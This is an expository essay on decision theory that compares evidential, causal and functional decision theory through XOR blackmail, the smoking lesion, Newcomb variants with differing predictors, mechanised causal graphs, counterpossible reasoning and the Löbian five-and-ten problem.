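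The agent has to start out expecting very strongly that she will choose badly. Let r be the probability that she takes the $100 because of a ray, and d the probability that she takes it deliberately. If she takes it, the probability that a ray has struck is r ÷ (r + d). Taking the $100 is the better option once d is more than about nine times r. Since r is minute, even a slight chance that she will take the money deliberately is enough to make taking it the better option. An agent who was certain she wouldn't take it deliberately would indeed leave it, but a critic of EDT still has to explain how she became so sure.

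### A letter about termites

XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised, is harder for an evidentialist to dismiss. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".) An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts, without error, whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

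- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay.

The letter explains this rule and asks for the $1,000. The agent receives it. Should she pay?

An EDT agent pays. Given that she has the letter, paying means there are no termites, so she expects to lose only the $1,000, whereas refusing means there are termites, so she expects to lose $1,000,000.

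Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how likely the termites were to begin with. At 1%, the two policies compare as follows:

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | Letter comes, she loses $1,000 | No letter, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

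The policy of paying costs $990 more on average and protects no houses. The predictor can collect $1,000 from 99% of EDT agents by sending them good news. Paying costs more as long as the house might be sound, so the initial probability of termites doesn't affect the comparison much.

The agent will still pay even if she knows exactly what she wants and how she reasons. In the lesion problem, smoking was evidence of the lesion because the lesion produced the desire to smoke, so an agent who already knew her desire learned nothing more from her choice. Termites don't influence anyone's desires or reasoning, and before the letter arrives, her willingness to pay is no evidence of whether she has them. The two become connected only when she learns that the letter has come, because the predictor sends it in just two of the four possible cases. In those cases, whether she pays reveals whether she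 has termites, and no fact about her own mind can screen that off.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ratification doesn't help either, because she pays even if she knows that she is going to pay. Their argument relies on the predictor foreseeing what she actually does. If she had decided to pay and then refused at the last minute, the predictor would have foreseen the refusal, and a letter would still mean termites. If the predictor had foreseen only her decision, then by Jeffrey's test she should refuse, since refusing would save her $1,000 whichever decision she supposed she had made.

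According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop an EDT agent from paying is to reduce her probability of paying to zero, so that she can't condition on it. They object to this remedy by citing Joyce's 2007 remark that EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice if it works only when somebody else identifies the best act and convinces the agent that she will perform it. Schwarz's point about certainty makes matters worse for EDT, because the remedy fails if the agent can condition on an act she is certain not to perform. Paying would then still look like good news to her.

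The case doesn't depend on an infallible predictor. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and sends the letter according to the prediction. An EDT agent who receives it thinks there is about a 0.01% chance of termites if she pays and a 50% chance if she refuses. She expects to lose about $1,100 by paying and $500,000 by refusing.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would have received the same letter, had the same termites and lost another $1,000. That would mean an infallible predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent thinks that if her decision function had output "pay", the predictor would not have sent a letter to a house with termites. She would have had the termites anyway, so she too sees nothing to gain by paying.

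### Can an evidentialist defend paying?

An evidentialist could accept the verdict. Among people who get the letter, those who pay have sound houses and lose $1,000, while those who refuse have termites and lose $1,000,000. She may argue that if the wealth of one-boxers counts in favour of one-boxing, this difference should count in favour of paying.

But the predictor has chosen who appears in that comparison. Out of 100 agents who would pay, 99 receive the letter and lose $1,000 each, while the one with termites receives no letter and loses $1,000,000. Out of 100 who would refuse, only the one with termites receives the letter. Each group has one infested house, but the payers lose $99,000 more in total. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, one-boxers are richer even when we count everyone who plays.

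The evidentialist can reply that she is choosing after the letter has come, so the people who never received one are irrelevant. An FDT theorist can't easily reject this reply outright, because she also asks agents to look beyond what they can see when the boxes are transparent, and the evidentialist refuses to take that step. A CDT agent can answer more simply that paying doesn't get rid of termites.

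The other reply is to choose a policy before the letter arrives. At that stage, neither policy is evidence about termites, so an evidentialist compares an expected loss of $10,990 from paying with $10,000 from refusing, and plans to refuse. An ordinary EDT agent would pay up to $990 in advance to bind herself to this plan, provided the predictor knew about it. Demski writes in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that he had long thought XOR blackmail was the main effective argument for CDT over EDT. He gave up that view because an updateless version of EDT also refuses, and he thinks agents should be updateless anyway.

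An evidentialist who takes this route has to keep to her plan and refuse when the letter comes, even though by then she believes that refusing means she has termites. She also gives up the defence of paying, which depended on considering only the agents who had received a letter.

### What is left of FDT's advantage on the lesion

In their abstract, Yudkowsky and Soares list the smoking lesion among the problems in which FDT agents achieve more utility than EDT agents. Their discussion supports a much weaker claim. An EDT agent who knows that she loves smoking, and that the lesion affects her choice only through that desire, will smoke, as an FDT agent does. FDT does better only if the EDT agent can't tell what she wants and doesn't apply Jeffrey's test. Even then, the statistics she is given in the original story are misleading unless she is unknowingly surrounded by people who reason differently.

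XOR blackmail is much better evidence than the smoking lesion against EDT for agents who update on what they observe. However, FDT does no better than CDT on it, and an evidentialist who chooses policies in advance can escape it. The lesion problem is still useful as a check on FDT. A theory on which agents should take predictions into account might also wrongly imply that they should give up smoking, but FDT does not imply this on the graph that Yudkowsky and Soares draw.

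## Do these theories separate correlation from causation, or assume the answer?

An FDT agent takes one box because her graph has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction, and she smokes because the graph has no arrow from that function to the cancer. If someone redrew the arrows, she would choose differently using the same formula. FDT therefore explains the difference between the two problems only if there is a reason for drawing the arrows this way that doesn't depend on the answers people want.

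Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion, which they call the basic intuition behind FDT, is that "predictor-like things" depend on an agent's future action and "lesion-like things" do not. A critic can fairly ask what makes a thing predictor-like. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the lesion's tendency to cause cancer does not depend "in the relevant sense" on whether the agent smokes. If the relevant sense is simply the one that makes smoking the right choice, they have assumed the answer.

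### Binding oneself in advance

The independent support for these theories is Yudkowsky's observation that a CDT agent would bind herself in advance to take one box but not to refrain from smoking. This contrast does not depend on timing, although she makes the first commitment before the prediction exists and would make the second when she already has the lesion or lacks it. Even if she could commit before the lesion formed, she would still decline, because her commitment would not affect whether it formed.

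Her reason for signing the first contract is entirely causal. So Yudkowsky's argument shows that the two problems differ in causal structure, because people's dispositions cause predictions but not lesions. It does not show that a decision function and a prediction are also related in some non-causal way.

The argument supplies a test that mentions neither functions nor FDT's preferred answers, which is whether the outcome would change if this one agent bound herself beforehand. It would change in Newcomb's problem but not in the smoking lesion, as FDT requires. But the psychological twin case gives the same result as the lesion. Once the twins are in separate rooms, binding one to cooperate leaves the other free to defect, so a CDT agent has no reason to bind herself. An FDT agent cooperates with her twin anyway, which requires a kind of dependence that Yudkowsky's comparison does not establish.

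### Which way the arrow points

Sjölander represents the causal difference between the two problems with graphs that include a variable for the agent's decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this variable to the prediction. In the smoking lesion, the agent's decision theory can affect her health and happiness only through whether she smokes. He notes that this would still be true if the lesion influenced which theory she followed, because that arrow would run from the lesion to the theory.

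This suggests a better criterion than a list of predictor-like things. The agent should take account of a correlation if the way she decides affects the outcome, and ignore it if something else produces both.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, built a general notation for this. A mechanised causal graph has an extra variable for the mechanism behind each ordinary variable. The mechanism behind the agent's act is her decision rule, which fixes how she responds to whatever she sees. For Newcomb's problem the main arrows are:

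Decision rule → Act → Payoff

Decision rule → Mechanism behind the prediction → Prediction → Payoff

Each theory then corresponds to an operation on the graph. An EDT agent conditions on the act and a CDT agent intervenes on it, each given what she has observed. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule and does not condition on her observations. With E for expected value and U for utility:

FDT: choose the rule r with the highest value of E(U | do(rule = r))

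MacDermott and colleagues do not draw the smoking lesion, which they say philosophers consider questionably well defined, but their method extends to it easily. If the lesion affects how people decide, it sits above the decision rule:

Lesion → Decision rule → Smoking → Payoff

Lesion → Cancer → Payoff

Intervening on the decision rule cuts the arrow from the lesion to the rule, so the probability of cancer doesn't change. The same formula then gives one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion, without anyone having to label anything as predictor-like.

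They also have a reason for the arrow from rule to prediction that doesn't depend on one-boxing being correct. Suppose that both boxes are transparent and that the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box. A contrary agent could take one box when box B is empty and both when it is full. This agent would make every prediction false, so nobody could consistently describe the predictor as accurate. The difficulty disappears if the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a particular sight, such as a full box B, because that response is a fact about the agent's rule.

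Every arrow so far can be an ordinary causal one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a CDT agent would also take one box if she chose a rule instead of an act and ignored her observations when choosing it. They call this theory updateless CDT. By the same reasoning, she would smoke. An agent who evaluates her rule instead of her act can therefore give both answers that FDT's defenders wanted without any new kind of dependence.

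Updateless CDT and FDT disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma. MacDermott and colleagues imagine two agents with identical source code, which a machine must compile before it runs. On a physical reading, intervening on one agent's rule means changing what her machine compiles the code into. This doesn't affect her twin's machine, so an updateless CDT agent defects. On a logical reading, the intervention means supposing that the code compiles differently wherever it is compiled. Her twin's rule then changes too, so an FDT agent cooperates. They call a graph with arrows for this logical dependence "logical-causal".

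### From a lesion to a simulation

Between the lesion and a predictor with a perfect copy of the agent lie many intermediate cases. The table arranges them by how closely the outcome is tied to the agent's reasoning:

| What settles whether she gets the million | Does it depend on her function's output? | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A lesion that changes desires | No | Smokes |
| A lesion that changes the decision rule | No | Smokes |
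| A predictor who goes by nationality | No | Takes both boxes |
| A predictor who uses statistics on other people's choices | Only if enough of them reason as she does | Takes one box or both |
| A predictor who works through the agent's argument | Yes | Takes one box |
| A predictor who simulates the agent | Yes | Takes one box |

The desire-changing lesion is the familiar one. The others need more explanation, and FDT's defenders do not all treat them alike.

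### A lesion that changes the decision rule

Neal describes a case in which the tickle defence cannot appeal to any difference in beliefs or desires. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone once believed, wrongly, that smokers got more cancer and that smoking was not the cause. Some smoked anyway and others refrained. Researchers later found that smokers really did get more cancer. A randomised trial showed that smoking did not cause it, and interviews showed that smokers and non-smokers had the same beliefs and desires. The only explanation left is that a lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that tells them to smoke.

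Ahmed and Eells, who both defend evidential reasoning, rejected the possibility that the lesion promotes smoking by affecting which decision theory people follow. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT give these people the same advice, so the lesion could not be working through their choice of theory. Neal answers that we can imagine a population in which everybody knows the facts. Eells argued that a lesion could not change which rule a rational person follows. Neal replies that this is true only of people who never make mistakes about decision theory, and that the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many people do make them.

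He thinks the agent should smoke. If you noticed that the people you consider rational get cancer more often than the people you consider irrational, you would hardly expect to protect your health by making a bad choice. He also imagines that the agent can pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion. An EDT agent would apparently pay and then smoke whatever the result, which he considers clearly irrational. This depends on an unstated assumption that paying for the test is about as good a sign of health as not smoking. That is plausible here, since a CDT agent would see no point in the test.

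Neal argues this from causal reasoning, but FDT gives the same verdict because the cancer does not depend on what any decision function outputs. An agent who is sure that she follows FDT values smoking at $1,000 more than refraining, as a CDT agent does. If she gives only probability r to following FDT, the margin is r × $1,000, because her output controls her act only if she follows FDT. She may also realise that if the lesion promotes every rule that recommends smoking, being an FDT agent is evidence that she has the lesion. Refraining would not change that, because she would still be someone whom the lesion could have inclined towards FDT.

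### Predictors who go by a trait

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objected that FDT does not recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor need not run or represent the agent's algorithm. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor asks only where people come from. Perhaps she knows how the agent acted in the past. Or perhaps she has painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle to leave the box behind. She only needs to do better than chance. MacAskill argued that, on the most natural reading of FDT, the link between prediction and choice in these cases is merely a statistical correlation, so an FDT agent takes both boxes.

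MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that Yudkowsky and Soares could simply accept two-boxing in these cases. Levinstein and Soares had already accepted it for a predictor who bases predictions on eye colour. MacAskill thought this would remove much of the motivation for FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

Suppose that 90% of Scots take one box, 90% of the English take both, and the predictor fills the opaque box only for Scots. An agent who knows she is English knows that the opaque box is empty, so an EDT agent would also take both boxes. Now suppose that the agent was adopted and thinks she is equally likely to be Scottish or English. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence of her ancestry, so she values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. An FDT agent gives herself a 50% chance of being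 Scottish whatever her function outputs, so she takes both boxes.

So only the adopted agent poses a problem for FDT, and the precommitment test favours FDT's answer, because a contract to take one box would not make her Scottish. But MacAskill is right that some one-boxers will be disappointed. Those who take one box because one-boxers usually leave rich have the same reason to do so here, and FDT does not support that choice.

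His example of the agent's past conduct is less convincing. If the predictor has watched her face the same problem before, her earlier choice was an output of the same function. The predictor's record then depends on that output, just as the scribe's note depends on what the calculator shows, so an FDT agent should take one box. A prediction based on other past behaviour, such as how she votes or what she buys, depends much less on her function.

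The usual statement of the problem also omits how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares first describe a predictor who has been right 99% of the time, and only later add that she builds an accurate model of the agent. The record may be enough for an EDT agent to decide. An FDT agent also has to judge how the predictor achieved it, though at the standard stakes, a chance of just over 0.1% that the predictor models the agent's reasoning is enough to justify taking one box.

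### Predictors who learn from other people's choices

Neal thinks that someone with enough money and few scruples could build a statistical predictor today. She would sort people into categories using ordinary facts, such as height, birthplace and whether they had studied philosophy, and find out how often each category takes one box. She would have to observe their choices rather than just ask, because people often act differently when the money is real. To do this, she would stage Newcomb problems with faked evidence of her accuracy. She would then lower the accuracy she claimed until her data allowed her to achieve it, and from then on the claim would be true.

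In one of his examples, 80% of the population belong to a category in which 5% of people take one box, and the rest belong to one in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts the majority choice in a person's category, she is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. She can make these rates roughly equal by forecasting one-boxing for a random 14% of the larger category, which makes her right about 77% of each group.

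He also discusses an experiment that Shafir and Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took only one box. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule based on those answers that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They had chosen the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on others. Even so, EDT and CDT conflict at any accuracy above 50.05%, unless what the participant knows about herself makes that accuracy irrelevant to her.

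Neal argues that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. If you knew every causal link between your choice and the prediction, such as a shared education or a book that many of your neighbours had read, you would see that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. He reasons that since this holds for every possible set of links, you should also take both boxes when you don't know which links are real. An FDT theorist would challenge the premise that it holds for every set. She agrees about education and books, but the predictor's data might also include people who compute the same decision function as the agent.

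Suppose for simplicity that the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category. In the category where 55% of people take one box, suppose 10% of people share the agent's decision function, which outputs "one box". If it had output "two boxes", only 45% would have taken one box, and the opaque box would be empty. An FDT agent in this category should therefore take one box. In the other category, where 5% of people take one box, a function shared by 10% of people could raise that figure to at most 15%. The prediction would stay the same, so an FDT agent there should take both boxes.

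The precommitment test and FDT again give different answers here. The predictor has already collected her data, and binding one more person would not change them. Wei Dai's argument about the predictor who studies genes follows the FDT pattern, because it relies on UDT agents being among the people she studied. Demski's concession and Dai's argument are compatible, but together they require the agent to estimate how many people in somebody else's data reason as she does, and nobody has said how similar their reasoning must be.

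The difficulty is even clearer in what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one prediction for everybody. She fills all the opaque boxes if most people would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice it favours. An agent who considers herself typical thinks there is an 80% chance that the majority chooses as she does, so EDT again recommends taking one box, with an expected payoff of $800,000 against $201,000 for taking both.

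One-boxers are never richer than two-boxers in the same population. If most people take one box, everyone finds the million and the two-boxers get an extra $1,000. If most people take both, the one-boxers get nothing. Neal concludes that the wealth of one-boxers, which persuades many people in the standard problem, doesn't support one-boxing here.

For an FDT agent, the answer depends on the size of the group that shares her decision function. If the group is 5% of the population, it can't overturn an 80% majority, and she should take both boxes. If it is more than 30% and all its members choose with the majority, a different output would turn that majority into a minority. (This ignores that the announced figure would also change.) Because the stakes are $1,000,000 against $1,000, she should take one box if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that her group is decisive. FDT's advice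 in realistic cases can therefore depend on a small probability that she has little means of estimating.

### Predictors who follow the reasoning

Some predictors rely on the agent's own reasoning without simulating it. A friend who knows the agent's arguments may work out what she will conclude, much as two calculators of different makes get the same sum. FDT treats the friend's prediction as depending on the agent's decision, so she takes one box.

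Sjölander mentions cruder signs that an agent's decision theory might affect, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity. MacDermott and colleagues have the agent intervene on her whole decision rule, so any nervous glance that the rule produces changes with it. Yudkowsky and Soares have her intervene on the function's output. If the glance comes early in her reasoning, before there is any output, it is not obvious that supposing a different output should change it. FDT could therefore treat a face-reader's prediction as depending on the agent's decision or as merely correlated with it, depending on which version she uses.

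A full simulation avoids this difficulty because it computes the agent's function from beginning to end. Neal thinks a predictor would need a full simulation to be around 99.99% accurate, because some people's choices depend on details like whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. He argues that a CDT agent should then take one box too, since she might be the simulation. If he is right that such accuracy requires a simulation, a near-perfect record is good evidence that the predictor does what FDT requires, but a record of 70% is not.

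### Does the advice change too suddenly?

MacAskill's second objection is that FDT draws a sharp line between an agent's predictions and other correlations, where he thinks none exists. He imagines a physical process S that makes people likely to take one box and also determines whether there is money in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing in this case. He then changes the case so that another agent inspects S and fills the box if S will make the chooser take one box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders would now recommend one-boxing because an agent is making predictions, and he finds it arbitrary that this should matter so much.

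These theories need not recommend one-boxing. If S is something like a gene, and the other agent simply reads it off, the money in both versions depends on the gene, not on the output of the decision function. Adding a person to the causal chain therefore makes no difference by itself, and an FDT agent takes both boxes in each version, as she does when the predictor looks at eye colour.

His other version is harder to answer. In it, S gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor reasoning about the agent. He argues that at some point a tiny change in S's physical makeup must switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one.

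It helps to separate the advice from the value of following it. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation with probability s and otherwise goes by a fixed trait. Let t be the probability that the trait leads her to fill the box. An FDT agent calculates:

One box: s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × t × $1,000,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − s) × t × $1,000,000

The trait adds the same amount to both sums, so one-boxing is worth s × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing:

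| Chance of a simulation | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000 |
| 0.05% | −$500 |
| 0.1% | $0 |
| 0.15% | $500 |
| 1% | $9,000 |
| 100% | $999,000 |

The advice switches at 0.1%, but the difference in expected utility between the two options changes smoothly and is zero at that point, so an agent who chooses wrongly near it loses almost nothing. Any theory that compares expected utilities has switching points like this. EDT has one where the predictor's accuracy reaches 50.05%.

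Sjölander reaches the same threshold from a causal model. He measures how much the probability of a two-boxing prediction rises if the agent follows CDT instead of EDT, and finds that EDT does better in Newcomb's problem once that increase exceeds the ratio of the small prize to the large one. In the example above, the increase is s. His result shows that dependence can come in degrees, but he asks which theory a policy-maker should promote in a population, so it doesn't settle what someone already facing the boxes should do.

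This answers MacAskill as long as s represents some real quantity. If the predictor sometimes simulates the agent, s is an ordinary probability. If the predictor is a single process that gradually becomes more sophisticated, an FDT theorist has to say how much its result would vary with the function's output, and sophistication is a poor guide to that. A crude device that searches the agent's notes for her final answer responds completely to her output, while a brilliant psychologist who has seen only her school reports may not respond to it at all.

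### Which function is a machine computing?

MacAskill's third objection is more fundamental, because he doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He describes a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none and omits it where ours shows one. If the foreigners use the sign as we do, their calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If they use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He thinks nothing about the machines themselves makes either description more correct. If so, it would be arbitrary whether Newcomb's predictor had run the agent's algorithm, and FDT would give no definite advice.

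An FDT theorist has a good reply about these two calculators. She only needs their displays to depend on the same sum, even if they run different algorithms. The displays do on either reading, since anyone who sees one can work out the other. Similarly, a predictor who knows that her simulation prints "two" when the agent would take one box still fills the box for one-boxers. The theorist cares about how the money varies with the agent's output, whatever anyone calls the symbols in between.

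MacAskill thinks the best response available is to define more carefully when two processes run the same computation. But he writes that most accounts rely on some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, very many processes count as running very many algorithms. If part of the US economy happened to match an FDT agent's algorithm, she would have to suppose that the economy changed along with her choice.

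One way to limit this problem is to require a mapping that someone could write down before knowing the answer. The Tokyo calculator meets this condition because a person who can read its display learns the sum from it. To read the sum off the economy, she would first have to work it out and then build a code that made the economy match. The restriction fits Yudkowsky's reason for introducing the extra node, which was to explain why an observer who doesn't know the product still expects two screens to agree. It rules out the most contrived matches but leaves open how to treat two reasoners who mostly agree, which is the case that matters for real predictors and for people in a statistical sample.

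### How could anyone find out?

For the other theories, MacDermott and colleagues can describe how an agent would get the information she needs. An EDT agent can record what similar agents do and receive when they face the same problem. A CDT agent needs an experiment in which someone assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experimenter assigns decision rules instead of acts.

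An experiment would settle much of the dispute about which causal arrows to draw. The experimenter would teach some people to take one box and others to take two before the predictor examines them. If both groups find the million equally often, the predictor is relying on something the teaching doesn't change, such as nationality. If the one-boxers find it more often, the difference measures how strongly the prediction responds to the way people decide. In the smoking lesion, teaching some people to smoke and others not to would make no difference to their cancer rates. To this extent, FDT theorists can base the distinction between a predictor and a lesion on evidence rather than assume it.

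However, the experiment can't reveal the logical arrows. Teaching one twin to cooperate doesn't change the other twin, and retraining one person doesn't change the statistician's old data. To test these arrows directly, the experimenter would have to change a computation's output everywhere at once. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged this gap, and MacDermott and colleagues call it an "epistemic problem" for FDT.

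MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a probably adequate substitute for FDT. An agent who follows it conditions on her decision rule instead of intervening on it, so she needs only observed correlations. She takes one box, whether or not she can see the million, and she cooperates with her twin. According to MacDermott and colleagues, she seems to depart from FDT only on problems whose legitimacy is doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. That exception is a serious drawback for someone who adopted FDT in order to take one box and smoke.

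## Can an agent suppose that a function gives an output it does not give?

An FDT agent has to reason with counterpossibles whenever she compares her options. The output of her decision function is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048, so all but one of the outputs she supposes are logically impossible.

The usual accounts of supposition fail here. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. In the standard theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, a conditional is true if its "then" part is true in the possible worlds most like ours where its "if" part is true. If there are no such worlds, the conditional counts as true whatever its "then" part is. So "If 7 were even, it would be divisible by 2" is true, but so is "If 7 were even, Paris would be in Japan".

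People do hear a difference between those two sentences, so some counterpossibles may be better than others. An FDT agent needs a theory of which ones are better, since her choice depends on what box B would contain if her function had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning existed yet. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks an account of counterpossibles.

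### What follows from a false sum?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes several problems, beginning with how mathematicians use impossible suppositions. To prove there is no largest prime, they suppose there is one and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. They accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, however absurd B is.

An agent who reasoned like this could not rank her options. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337, then subtracting the actual sum, 7336, from both sides would give 0 = 1. Multiplying by a million would give 0 = 1,000,000, so a box containing no money would also contain a million dollars. In the same way, she could conclude both that box B would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would be full.

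She could refuse to draw the absurd consequences, but then her probabilities become inconsistent. Say her function in fact outputs "one box", and this follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic. When she supposes that it outputs "two boxes", she gives that output a probability of 1. She must also remain certain of the axioms, because someone who is unsure whether 0 = 1 can't calculate a payoff. But anything that follows from certainties must also be certain, so "one box" has a probability of 1 too. The probabilities of two incompatible outputs then add up to 2, and Schwarz concludes that she is no longer using a probability function in the classical sense.

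The incoherence in an FDT agent's probabilities is less damaging than it sounds, because nobody's probabilities for mathematical claims are fully coherent. Coherence would require certainty about every theorem, including those no one has thought of. But ordinary incoherence comes from ignorance and can be reduced by more thought, whereas an FDT agent has to maintain hers deliberately, even after she has worked out what her function does.

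Schwarz's third worry is that we have no good model for supposing general facts, even possible ones. We know roughly how to suppose that someone struck a match at noon, by imagining a small change just before noon and working forward. But a function's output is a general fact with no time or place, so there is no point at which to make such a change.

### Which other outputs would change?

If an agent supposes that her function gives a different output for one problem, can she assume that its outputs for other problems stay the same? Schwarz warns that if she can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

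Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and today a stranger offers her $1,000 with no conditions. If she thinks a function that output "accept" today would also output "two boxes" tomorrow, accepting seems to cost her a million dollars, so she turns down the $1,000. To avoid this, she has to hold tomorrow's output fixed, but FDT's defenders have not given a general rule for when to do so.

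A UDT agent chooses a whole policy, so she doesn't have to guess how her own other outputs would change. She still has to work out how other people's functions would change.

A recent forum post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, focuses on this question. Its author argues that there could be no fact about whether his brother's algorithm would give a different output if his own did. He reasons that both outputs are mathematically necessary, and that it makes no sense to ask how one necessary truth would differ if another did. He concludes that FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

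The post considers using correlations instead. The agent would ask what she should expect other algorithms to output if she learned her own output, and would ignore correlations with things that are not algorithms, such as lesions. The author objects with a modified smoking lesion, in which an algorithm checks whether someone has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Refraining is now evidence about what another algorithm did, so the agent refrains. This assumes that she conditions on what "my algorithm" outputs. The output of a fully specified function would give her no evidence about who has the lesion, as in the original problem, but to condition on it she must again assign a probability to something false.

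### Does Joyce's theorem carry over?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a representation theorem that Joyce published in 1999. It shows that an agent acts as though she were maximising expected utility if her preferences and her judgements of likelihood satisfy certain axioms. The theorem does not specify how she should suppose that she performs an act. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT and CDT differ on this point and that the theorem covers both.

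Schwarz doubts that an agent can suppose this, because Joyce requires that supposing an act leave the agent with coherent probabilities and make her certain that she performs the act. Supposing something impossible, such as a function giving a different output, may make her probabilities incoherent. FDT can also fail to make her certain that she performs the act. For example, suppose a blackmailer threatens only people he thinks will pay. If the agent's function outputs "refuse", she probably never receives a threat, so supposing that output does not make her certain that she refuses one.

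An FDT theorist might avoid the second problem by applying the theorem to outputs instead of acts, since supposing the output "refuse" does make that output certain, but the problem of coherence would remain. Schwarz regards a representation theorem as desirable but optional, so FDT could be defended without one. Its defenders would then lose an argument that it has the same foundations as CDT.

### Unproved claims and known falsehoods

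Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false and only finitely many pairs of primes differed by two. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, but either it or its denial is probably contradictory, so mathematicians can reason usefully about a claim that may be impossible. An FDT agent needs the narrower skill of judging how a prediction would change if her function had a different output. People already show some of this skill when they notice that someone is predicting them and take it into account.

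To make this precise, Yudkowsky and Soares want an operation, written "true", that adjusts an agent's probabilities to fit a supposed mathematical claim. For example, it might give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis (another unproved conjecture) would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. They admit it isn't clear how to define the operation, so they have the agent start with a graph of what depends on what.

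The comparison with mathematicians works best when the agent doesn't yet know her own output. For all that someone wondering about the twin prime conjecture knows, it could be true or false. The observer of the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune was in the same position when she gave 669,186 and 669,168 an even chance of being the product. Once she multiplies the numbers and gets 669,186, she can remember being unsure, but she can no longer assign a useful probability to 669,168.

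FDT agents are often in this later position. To evaluate taking both boxes, an agent who expects to take one must suppose something she is almost sure is false. If she has proved it false, probabilities conditional on it are undefined. She could avoid working out her choice too early, but then her decision would depend on stopping her reasoning at the right moment, as it did when Omega used a digit of pi.

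Another defence treats these suppositions as tools. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to notes on scratch paper, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls counterfactual reasoning a conceptual tool. On that paper's account, every decision theory has the agent imagine worlds that differ from the real one, with large changes in EDT, minimal ones in CDT, and something in between in FDT. An agent can write "suppose I output 'two boxes'" without believing in an impossible world, but she still needs rules for what to write next. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point in *Embedded Agency* when they argue that even if agents invent their counterfactuals, intelligent agents are doing something that works, and we don't understand what it is.

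### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate what can happen if an agent uses only ordinary logic for its suppositions. A program must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It has access to its own source code and to that of its very simple universe, which pays out whatever the program takes. Write A for the bill it takes and U for the amount it receives. The program searches for proofs of statements of this form:

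If A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y

If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10. Since $10 is obviously better, one would expect the search to fail. But if the search is long enough, the program always takes the $5. To see why, call the following statement S:

S: if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The program will find it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the $5.
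2. It then receives $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so "A = 10" is false. In classical logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the second half of S is also true.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. The program can prove this much by examining its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, it follows that S has a proof.
6. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

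The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. It applies to systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is:

If the system proves "□P → P", then it also proves P.

Löb showed that a consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can also prove outright.

His proof relies on three facts about provability, which the lecture-notes chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out. If a system proves a statement, it can prove that the statement is provable. It can also prove that if "A → B" and A are provable, then B is provable, and that any provable statement is provably provable.

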